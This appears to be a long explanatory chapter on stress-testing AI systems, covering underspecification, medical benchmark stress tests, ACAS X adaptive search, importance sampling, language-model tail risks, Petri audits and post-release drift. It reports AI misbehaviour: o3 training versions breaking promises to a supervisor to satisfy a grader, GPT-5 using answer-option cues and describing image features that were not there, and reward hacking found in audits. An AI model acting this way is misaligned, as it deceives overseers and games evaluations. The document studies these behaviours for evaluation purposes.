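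The closest recent parallel to the 50 image classifiers is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech system built on a language model six times, with different random seeds, using 460 hours of clear English recordings. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on similar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version with the lowest error rate on the familiar recordings had the highest on Common Voice. The seed also affected how unequally the system treated different speakers. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, the six versions' results spanned 4.68 points, while the usual margin of error for a single version was 1.76 points wide. More varied training data reduced these effects but did not remove them.

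A model's aims can also be underspecified. If training always rewards the behaviour that developers want, a model that pursues the reward looks the same as one that does what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two using a late training version of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewards finishing the task, and another on documents in which it rewards honesty. They then gave each copy a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise in 87% of attempts and the second in 9%. With an earlier training version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training.

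The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a model might recognise a statement in the prompt as a test. The result applies to unreleased training versions of o3, not the product, but no ordinary test in which the grader rewards what the developers want could have produced it.

Few developers can afford to train a leading model 50 times, so buyers usually see only one trained version and cannot know how differently another would have behaved. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. A supplier who retrains the retinal model therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the data and the ordinary test score are unchanged.

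### Medical questions without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied stress tests to medical benchmarks on which leading models were scoring well. The Microsoft Research team tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Most of the tests used multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that pair a short patient description with one or more images.

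The first test removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy on 743 NEJM questions fell from 80.9% to 67.6%, and GPT-4o's fell from 66.9% to 37.3%. On 1,141 questions from the journal *JAMA*, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Doctors who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most of the *JAMA* questions could be answered from the text alone, so a high *JAMA* score is poor evidence that a model can read medical images.

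The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that doctors agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would get 20% right. They ran the questions with and without images and altered the options in several ways. GPT-5's results follow.

| Answer options | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| In a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
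| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced by options from other questions | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 should have scored about 20% on the original questions by guessing, but it scored nearly twice that. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced all the wrong options, so the clue must have come from the original set of options. The model may have learned which diagnoses tend to be correct when listed with those alternatives, or it may have seen the questions in training, since many are available online. The "Unknown" option let it say that it could not tell, yet its score rose, so it mostly treated "Unknown" as another wrong answer to eliminate.

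GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it often declined to answer. Declining counts as a failure on a benchmark, but a doctor who forgot to attach the X-ray would prefer it to a confident guess.

The paper describes models as changing their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, but its evidence on reordered options is weaker than this implies. Without images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of the 175 questions correctly after the options were reordered, and some of that drop could be chance. With images, which is how people would use the system, most models did about as well or slightly better after reordering.

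In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. A model that ignored images would have repeated its old answers, nearly all of them now wrong, so both models must have used the new image in many cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. The fall is too large to dismiss, but the test cannot show how much of it came from poor use of images and how much from harder images.

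Finally, the team found that some correct answers came with explanations describing features that the image did not contain, or an image that the model had never received. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for most of the models.

Gu and colleagues combine the first five tests into one robustness score, but anyone choosing a model would learn more from the separate results. The first component lowers a model's score if its accuracy falls without images, and the second lowers it if the model does better than chance without them. On questions that require the image, a model that reads images properly should fall to chance when they are missing, so the first component penalizes the result that the second favors. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones, but a buyer can repeat the first test on a new model by deleting the images.

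### Choosing conditions from hazards

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as infeasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. One stress test cannot replace the others. D'Amour and colleagues found in their experiments that models that did well on one stress test often did no better than average on another. They recommend designing tests around the requirements of each application instead of relying on a standard set.

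A tester can start by listing hazards, which are circumstances that could lead to harm, and tracing how each one could cause injury. In retinal screening, for example, a photograph may be blurred because the patient moved or the operator focused badly. *Toward Reliable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* explains that early signs of disease may be only a few pixels wide and that blur makes them harder to detect. If the model then returns "no referral", the patient goes untreated. To test for this, the tester varies the amount of blur, uses photographs with small lesions and counts cases of missed disease. An upside-down photograph might also confuse the model, but the tester can leave it off the list if the clinic's camera cannot produce one.

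The health service can rank the hazards by how often they occur, how serious the result is and whether another part of the system would catch the error. Records of past failures and interviews with camera operators help complete the list. Automated searches can add conditions that nobody thought of.

### Raising the severity in steps

Testing at a single level of difficulty gives little information, because every model passes if the blur is slight and fails if it is extreme. Testers therefore raise the severity in steps and plot the results as a severity curve.

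*Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* provides such a curve for EVisionAI, a retinal screening system, by grading real photographs for clarity. Mild and moderate loss of clarity did not affect the system's performance. Sensitivity fell to 81.0% when the area around the optic nerve was least clear, and to 87.5% when the centre of the retina was least clear. Specificity hardly changed, so clinic staff would see no rise in false alarms to warn them that the system was missing more disease.

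The next table shows invented results for two retinal models. The tester used a computer to blur photographs of the same 400 diseased eyes to five levels. The table also shows the share of photographs at each level of blur in two clinics, where the second clinic has less experienced operators.

| Blur level | First clinic | Second clinic | Model A sensitivity | Model B sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
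| 0 (none) | 70% | 40% | 93% | 93% |
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 93% | 92% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 12% | 90% | 80% |
| 4 | 2% | 8% | 84% | 55% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 60% | 30% |

The models are equal on sharp photographs. If disease is equally common at every level of blur, the tester can multiply a model's sensitivity at each level by the share of photographs at that level and add the results. In the first clinic, model A would catch 92.3% of diseased eyes and model B 90.7%, so both would meet the 90% requirement. In the second, model A would catch 90.1% and model B only 84.6%. An ordinary test in the first clinic could not have predicted the results in the second. With the curve, the health service can estimate the result for any clinic whose mix of photographs it knows.

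The health service needs to set the acceptable loss before it sees the results. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 85% up to level 3, and requires the software to reject photographs from level 4 onward so that staff can take another or refer the patient. Model A meets the first condition. Model B falls below 85% somewhere between levels 2 and 3. Its sensitivity at level 3 is 80%, with a margin of error of about four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The tester can add intermediate levels to find where the fall begins. Both models still need a test of whether the software rejects the worst photographs, which the software in the Punjab study failed to do.

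### Are the conditions arbitrary?

A developer whose model fails a stress test may object that the tester chose conditions to make it fail. Any system breaks if conditions are bad enough, and few people would blame a classifier for misclassifying an image reduced to a few coarse blocks. D'Amour and colleagues' results support part of this objection, because results differed far more between models on pixelated images than on the natural photographs in ObjectNet. A tester who relied only on artificial damage could exaggerate the problem.

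Altering an input may also change its correct answer or leave it without one. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which varies the prompts given to language models, counts an automatically detected mismatch between the output and the expected answer as the model's error only after an audit confirms that the altered prompt was valid. For the retinal model, specialists can grade a sample of the blurred photographs without seeing the originals. If they can no longer find the disease at level 5, the correct output at that level is "unreadable", and high sensitivity is not a reasonable requirement.

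How realistic a condition has to be depends on what the tester wants to learn. If a severity curve is meant to predict results in a clinic, the blur must be realistic, so the tester should compare the simulated blur with some photographs that really are out of focus. Few doctors would knowingly submit a question without its image, but removing the images from the question sets showed that a model could score well without the information it was supposed to use. A condition can also be realistic but rare. Waymo's cars seldom met freeway closures, yet errors there endangered road workers.

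A failed stress test should block release if the condition can occur in permitted use, the loss exceeds the agreed limit by more than chance would explain, and nothing else in the system prevents the harm. Suppose the first clinic belongs to a service that screens 100,000 eyes a year, of which 3,000 are diseased. About 120 of the diseased eyes would have photographs at blur level 3. Model B would miss 24 of them, compared with about 8 if the same photographs were sharp. Unless the software rejects these photographs or staff check them, the service would miss about 16 more diseased eyes a year because of a known fault.

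Instead of repairing the model, the developer may be able to rule out its use under one of those conditions. The FDA limited IDx-DR to one camera model, which avoids failures on other cameras only if clinics can follow the restriction. A health service cannot reasonably exclude people aged 65 and over from diabetic eye screening, so addressing a sensitivity of 82.5% in that group requires a lower cut-off, a human check or a better model.

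If the training procedure is underspecified, the developer can also train several models and keep the one that does best on the stress test. The stress test is then part of development, so the developer needs new photographs taken under the same conditions for the final evaluation.

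## How are the worst cases searched for, and what does it mean when none is found?

A stress test built from a list of hazards covers only the hazards on the list. Testers can look for others by drawing cases at random, but when failures are rare, the system handles nearly all of those cases well. A search program instead uses the results of earlier cases to choose the next ones, so more of the cases it tests are close to failure.

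Random sampling can waste a lot of effort, as in tests of aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X is an American system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or stay level. Its testers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites a near mid-air collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000 for one large set of simulated encounters. At that rate, a tester would have to simulate about 5,700 random encounters, on average, to see one near mid-air collision.

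### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing needs a simulator of both the system and its surroundings. The simulator moves forward in short steps, and at each step something happens that the system doesn't control, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn. Lee and colleagues call these events disturbances. A probability model based on records or expert knowledge gives the likelihood of each one. An ordinary simulation draws disturbances at random from this model, but adaptive stress testing uses a search program to choose them.

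The program receives a numerical reward for each run. Every step adds the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability, so a less likely disturbance lowers the reward more. A run that ends in failure gets a large bonus, while one that ends safely loses points according to how far it was from failure, measured for aircraft by how close they came to each other. This penalty allows the program to improve before it has found any failure, because a run where the aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores better than one where they pass 3,000 feet apart.

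The logarithms steer the search away from failures that are possible but very unlikely, such as a self-driving car hitting an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. Suppose the program finds two paths to a near-collision. In one, a pilot suddenly dives towards the other aircraft, a one-in-a-million event. The other combines three mildly unusual manoeuvres with probabilities of 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20, or one in 4,000 together. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the paths score −13.8 and −8.3 before the bonus, and the program keeps the more likely one.

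Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. It stores the sequences of disturbances tried so far as a branching tree, returns most often to branches with high rewards, and sometimes tries less-explored ones. The researchers had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read, so the search controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure the search finds.

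### What the search found in ACAS X

The team tested prototypes of the system while the Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They took 100 starting positions for two aircraft from a statistical model of American radar records and ran the search 2,000 times from each. The search found a near-collision from 18 of the 100 positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near-collisions.

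In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to an instruction. The pilot then began to climb from below the other aircraft, and a reversal came too late. Searches with three aircraft found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to give all three the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

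The team also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the search when it found a case where only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. The results contributed to the safety case for ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

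The figure of 18 in 100 does not measure how often ACAS X fails in flight, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the program then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. The simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of other aircraft, so some of the sudden manoeuvres are even less likely than the probability model implies. It also gave ACAS X perfect sensor readings, so the search could not find failures caused by wrong readings. A talk at the 2025 JuliaCon conference, *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, covers a similar two-aircraft problem in which observation errors are the source of trouble.

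The talk demonstrates methods from the current textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, which MIT Press scheduled for November 2026. Kochenderfer also worked on the ACAS X study. The book covers falsification (the search for any failure), estimates of failure probability, formal methods and monitoring during operation. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most extreme one. A developer who repairs that failure and stops may leave quite different ones in place.

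### Importance sampling

A search finds failures but does not measure how often they occur. Importance sampling estimates their frequency by drawing cases from a distribution in which failures are common and then correcting for the oversampling.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of case *x* in ordinary use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

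The tester draws cases with different probabilities, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is the average of *f*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over cases drawn from *q*. The tester therefore weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), adds up the weights and divides by the number of cases drawn.

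Suppose the health service wants to know how often its retinal software returns "no referral" for a photograph it should have rejected as unreadable. The clinic's records give the share of each kind of photograph, and the tester deliberately includes a much higher share of the difficult ones than the clinic sees. The figures are invented, and the tester does not know the failure rates in advance.

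| Photograph | Share in clinic | Failure rate | Share in test | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Half-closed eyelid | 0.1% | 50% | 40% | 0.0025 | 200 |
| All others | 98.9% | 0% | 20% | 4.945 | 0 |

The software fails on 240 of the 1,000 test photographs, but that 24% results from the tester's choices. The weighted estimate is (40 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.0025)/1,000, or 0.15%, which is the true rate in the clinic. Its standard error is about 0.015 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain one or two failures and have a standard error of 0.12 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. The tester would need about 62,000 random photographs to match the weighted test's precision.

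A poor choice of *q* can give a precise but wrong answer. If the tester doesn't think of eyelids and draws half the photographs from cataract cases and half from the others, the estimate is 0.10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. The true rate is outside the interval, and the tester can't detect the omission from the results. The formula works only if every kind of case that can fail has some chance of entering the sample.

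Including a kind of case too rarely causes a different problem. Suppose the software also fails on one in 10,000 of the other photographs, which raises the true rate to 0.16%. The test includes only 200 of these photographs, so about 98% of such tests contain no failure of this kind and give an estimate near 0.15%. In the remaining 2%, a single failure with a weight of 4.945 lifts the estimate to about 0.64%, four times the true rate. The estimates from many tests would average out to the true rate, but a tester who runs only one test can't rely on that averaging.

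The weights are also only as accurate as the clinic's records. If cataracts affect 3% of photographs, not the recorded 1%, the true rate in the original example is 0.35%, but the tester still reports 0.15%.

Good weights are harder to obtain for long sequences of events, because the weight of a path is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio is either 0.8 or 1.25, the weight after 50 steps can be anywhere from about 0.00001 to 70,000, so a few paths may determine the whole estimate. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) say that earlier methods cannot handle such problems and propose one that adapts its sampling to the state of the system.

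### Rare answers from language models

Language models suit importance sampling in one respect, because they assign a probability to every word or part of a word they might write next. Anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the probability of a whole answer instead of estimating it from records.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used this to measure how often small open models give harmful answers. They first asked five models 313 harmful questions, without tricks to get around their training. When they took one answer per question, choosing the most likely word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

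They then made an unsafe version of each model by adding fixed numbers to its internal calculations, which made refusals less likely. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. If the change is too strong, the unsafe version writes answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes unreliable. The team searched for a suitable strength, blended in the original model's probabilities, and could let the original model finish answers the unsafe one had begun. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many.

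These figures depend on a language model's judgments of which answers were harmful, and its mistakes especially affect the count of questions with at least one harmful answer. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions would appear to have a harmful answer even if the tested model never gave one. Olmo's lower result suggests that the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than that, at least among Olmo's answers.

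A precise estimate for one question is also a poor guide to similar questions. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

### Forecasting from a small sample

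A developer who can test a thousand questions may need to know what will happen over a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this with extreme-value statistics, which engineers also use to predict floods higher than any on record. They measure the probability of the unwanted behaviour for each test question, then study how the highest probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.

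*Q*(*n*) is the highest probability expected among *n* questions. Under fairly general conditions, the method predicts that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. If the worst question in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. It would then shrink to about 2.7 for the worst question in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which means probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A behaviour that the developer would probably never see in a small test could then appear regularly for anyone who repeated the worst question.

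Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest results. Their main experiments concerned requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 questions to make forecasts for 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the results, underestimated it 72% of the time.

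A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, though it is narrow enough to separate one in a million from one in a hundred. The models date from 2024, and most experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same instructions. Angell and colleagues' method can supply better probabilities for the forecast. The harder problem is that the forecast relies on questions in use resembling those in the sample. Attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and a trend fitted to old questions doesn't account for that.

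### Searching for conflicts in a specification

The searches described so far look for cases where a system breaks a known rule, but the rules can also be flawed. Developers of language models set out how a model should behave in a document called a model specification, which they publish or use internally. Two of its principles may conflict, or the document may not cover a situation.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such situations. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user preparing to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve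 the company's IT costs. A model can follow the instruction or give sound business advice, but not both. The team also wrote versions in which the user leans towards one of the values. This produced over 410,000 scenarios, including a varied subset of more than 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the team measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. More than 70,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement across most of the models. The team reasoned that a clear specification should lead models trained on it to similar answers, so disagreement indicates where to look for a fault.

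To check this, the team had three models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges found, by majority vote, that all five failed to follow it in 0.7% of the scenarios where the five disagreed least and in 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, the team found principles that contradict each other. In other scenarios, very different answers all passed, which suggests that the specification was too vague to distinguish good answers from poor ones.

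The 9.7% figure depends heavily on the judges. Pairs of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was only 0.42 out of 1 after correcting for chance. Counting an answer as a failure if any one judge objected raises the figure to 49.4%. Some of this disagreement is useful because it came from different readings of the same wording, which the specification's writers can clarify. A fault shared by all five models could come from their training rather than the specification's text, so someone still has to read the cases. The method also misses scenarios in which every model gives the same bad answer.

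### Automated audits of behaviour

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the search. A researcher describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model deceives its user to finish a task. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates the model's environment over several turns of conversation. A "judge" model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In the first demonstration, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, along with changes intended to make the tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

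An audit can go wrong because the simulated situation is implausible or because the judge misreads the transcript. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured plausibility with a "realism win rate", which is higher when Petri's transcripts are harder to distinguish from real use. In audits for reward hacking, the average rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor received real instructions, tool descriptions and code. The share of runs in which the models cheated did not change significantly, so for this behaviour the less realistic audits may not have been misleading.

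The realism win rate does not measure how often the judge is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain misconduct, and the judge flags 8 of them along with 5% of the harmless ones. People then read about 58 flagged transcripts and discard 50 as false alarms, but this review does not catch the two cases the judge missed. If they also read 100 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they would still have an 80% chance of finding neither. Measuring how often a judge misses rare misconduct therefore requires transcripts already known to contain it.

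### What follows from a failure, and from none

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a system breaks an absolute rule, such as the health service's rule that the software must never return "no referral" when no retina is visible. It does not disprove a claim about how often the system fails, because the search may have found the only such photograph in a million. If the failure occurred in a simulator, the tester also has to check that the real system and its surroundings could produce it.

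A search that finds no failure is harder to interpret. When Lee and colleagues' program found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting positions, they could not tell whether none was possible or the program had missed one. The rule of three does not help, because it applies only to independent cases sampled as they occur in use, and a search deliberately chooses its cases differently. Two thousand unsuccessful runs may all have tried variations of the same manoeuvre.

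How much an empty search should reassure anyone depends on its chance of finding a failure if there is one. Call this chance *r*, and let *g* be the probability, before the search, that the system has a serious fault. After an empty search, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a fault as

*g*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *gr*).

Suppose *g*, the probability that a fault exists before the search, is 50%. If a search that would catch nine faults in ten finds nothing, the probability falls to 9%. If the search would catch only two in ten, it falls to 44%. If the search cannot reach the fault at all, the probability stays at 50%, however many runs are made.

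The simulator sets a limit on *r*. Suppose it can reproduce only half of the faults the system might have, for example because it leaves out sensor errors. Even a perfect search of that simulator that finds nothing reduces the probability of a fault only from 50% to 33%. More computing time can't lower it further, so the tester has to improve the simulator or test the real system.

Testers can estimate part of *r* by planting known faults in copies of the system and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. The result applies only to faults like the planted ones, and people tend to plant faults they can imagine. A team that did not think of half-closed eyelids when it chose the photographs is unlikely to plant a fault involving them, so somebody outside the team should choose at least some of the faults.

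## What can change after release, and which changes do harm?

Even after the most thorough search, the test results may no longer apply if the clinic buys a new camera, sees different patients or adopts a new definition of disease. Some of these changes are harmless, but others do serious harm even though the photographs look the same as before.

### Inputs, right answers and the relation between them

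Call a photograph *x* and its right answer, "refer" or "no referral", *y*. The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the clinic meets a particular photograph together with a particular right answer. There are two ways to split it:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*).

P(*x*) is how common each photograph is, and P(*y* given *x*) is how likely each answer is for that photograph. P(*y*) is how common each answer is, and P(*x* given *y*) describes what photographs of diseased or healthy eyes look like. Researchers distinguish the following forms of drift by which of these parts changes.

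| Form of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input drift (covariate shift) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | A new operator takes more blurred photographs |
| Prevalence drift (label shift) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | Fewer patients have disease, but diseased eyes look as they did before |
| Concept drift | P(*y* given *x*) | Sometimes P(*x*) | Specialists start treating a milder stage of disease |

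The forms overlap because a change in prevalence can also change P(*y* given *x*). Suppose a faint spot is equally common in healthy and diseased eyes. If 10% of eyes are diseased, an eye with the spot has a 10% chance of disease. If prevalence falls to 2%, that chance also falls to 2%, even though the disease looks the same. "Concept drift" here therefore means a change in P(*y* given *x*) that a change in prevalence does not explain.

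Other writers use the terms differently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) and the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) both use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution. Webb and colleagues also use "prior probability shift" for a change in P(*y* given *x*), while *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses it for a change in P(*y*). An operator warned of "concept drift" therefore has to ask what changed.

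The right repair depends on what changed. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites an experiment by Roschewitz and colleagues on recalibration, which means adjusting a model's risk scores so that a score of 0.3 again corresponds to a 30% chance of disease. Recalibration could make the scores less accurate when a change in disease prevalence was mistaken for a change in the inputs.

### Fewer diseased eyes, the same model

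Suppose the retinal system has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 90%, and the clinic photographs 10,000 eyes a year. At first 10% of the eyes are diseased, but after several rounds of screening and treatment, only 2% are.

| | 10% diseased | 2% diseased |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased eyes | 1,000 | 200 |
| True alarms | 930 | 186 |
| Missed eyes | 70 | 14 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 51% | 16% |

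With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*, the share of true alarms is

*sp*/(*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The model has not changed, yet five in six of the eyes it flags are now healthy. Overall accuracy barely changes (90.3% before, 90.1% after), so an operator who tracked only accuracy would not notice. Whether the change does harm depends on the service. The specialists receive fewer referrals and the model misses fewer diseased eyes, but the specialists may stop taking its alarms seriously. To bring the share of flagged eyes that are diseased back to 51% at the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 98%. Raising the cut-off alone cannot achieve this.

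The calculation assumes that diseased eyes look the same as before. After several rounds of screening, the remaining disease is probably newer and fainter, so sensitivity may fall too.

The same effect appeared in a risk algorithm used across the US Veterans Health Administration, which estimates each patient's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated its scores for more than five million veterans a year and examined the tenth with the highest risk. From 2016 to 2020, the share of that group who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. Accuracy was stable, and the group still included about 48% of all patients who were hospitalized or died.

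Most of the fall occurred because a smaller share of veterans went into hospital or died within 90 days (3.0%, down from 3.8%), while the high-risk group stayed at a tenth. Even if the algorithm had caught the same share of cases in both years, the share of alarms that were true would have fallen to about 14.4%. Kolla and colleagues also suspected shifts in inputs such as hospital stays and office visits, but retraining the algorithm without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

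### A harmless change and a harmful one

The size of an input change is a poor guide to its harm. In the invented blur test described earlier, model A caught 93% of diseased eyes in both sharp and slightly blurred (level 1) photographs. Suppose a new operator joins the first clinic, and the share of sharp photographs falls from 70% to 35% while the share at level 1 rises from 15% to 50%. Sensitivity stays at 92.3%, and if the false alarm rate is also the same at both levels, the change is harmless. If the same 35% of photographs had moved to level 5, where model A catches only 60% of diseased eyes, sensitivity would have fallen to about 81%.

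Now suppose the photographs stay the same but a new treatment makes earlier referral worthwhile. The health service widens its definition of disease, so 1,500 of the 10,000 eyes now count as diseased instead of 1,000. The model already flags 150 of the 500 added eyes, which used to count as false alarms. It now catches 1,080 of the 1,500 diseased eyes, so its sensitivity has dropped from 93% to 72%, and it misses 420 diseased eyes instead of 70.

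The clinic would not see this in its routine figures. The photographs look the same, the model still flags 1,830 eyes, and the share of true alarms has risen from 51% to 59%. To find the problem, somebody has to apply the new definition to the eyes that the model did not flag. Webb and colleagues call a change in P(*y* given *x*) that leaves P(*x*) the same "pure class drift". They give tax law as an example of a changing relation between inputs and answers, because when the law changes, the attributes that mark a taxpayer as compliant change too.

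In real hospitals, too, a change that sounds minor can do more harm than one that sounds serious. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. Two of the hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version, and the researchers found no resulting shift in the data. At another hospital, doctors ordered fewer of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The model then became worse at ranking patients who died above patients who survived. Among patients with respiratory disease, its chance of ranking such a pair correctly fell by about 12 percentage points. The model had presumably relied on results from tests that doctors now ordered less often.

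### Changes in the system, its users and its task

Let *f*(*x*) be the system's output for input *x*. Its error rate is

Σ P(*x*, *y*) × [*f*(*x*) ≠ *y*],

where the bracket equals 1 if the output is wrong and 0 if it is right. The sum runs over every combination of input and right answer. All the changes described so far alter P(*x*, *y*). A change in the system alters *f*, so the error rate can rise even if the patients, photographs and definition of disease stay the same.

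For a product built on a language model, *f* includes the model version, the prompt, the tools and the software that serves the model. A provider can change some of these without telling its users. If a shop edits its chatbot's prompt to make refusals more polite, the edit may also change which refunds the chatbot grants.

Medical software has similar dependencies. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, exported one cross-sectional eye scan in three file formats and ran the same model, which outlines the layers of the eye, on each version. The model outlined the layers correctly in one version, left gaps in the retina in another, and failed to trace a faint boundary in the third. They also describe an upgrade to a widely used image-management platform that changed the resolution of exported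 images. A clinic might install such an upgrade for its security features without thinking of it as a change to the AI system.

People also adapt to a system. Suppose the camera operators at first question doubtful results and catch 20 of the 70 diseased eyes that the model misses each year. After a year of mostly correct results, they check less carefully and catch only five. The number of diseased eyes left untreated rises from 50 to 65, but a test of the model alone would show no change. At workshops held by NIST in 2025, a participant called such changes in users' behaviour "interpretive drift". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a gap in current monitoring, along with missing performance baselines and the difficulty of keeping up with vendors' releases. The report collects practitioners' views and does not measure how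 common these problems are.

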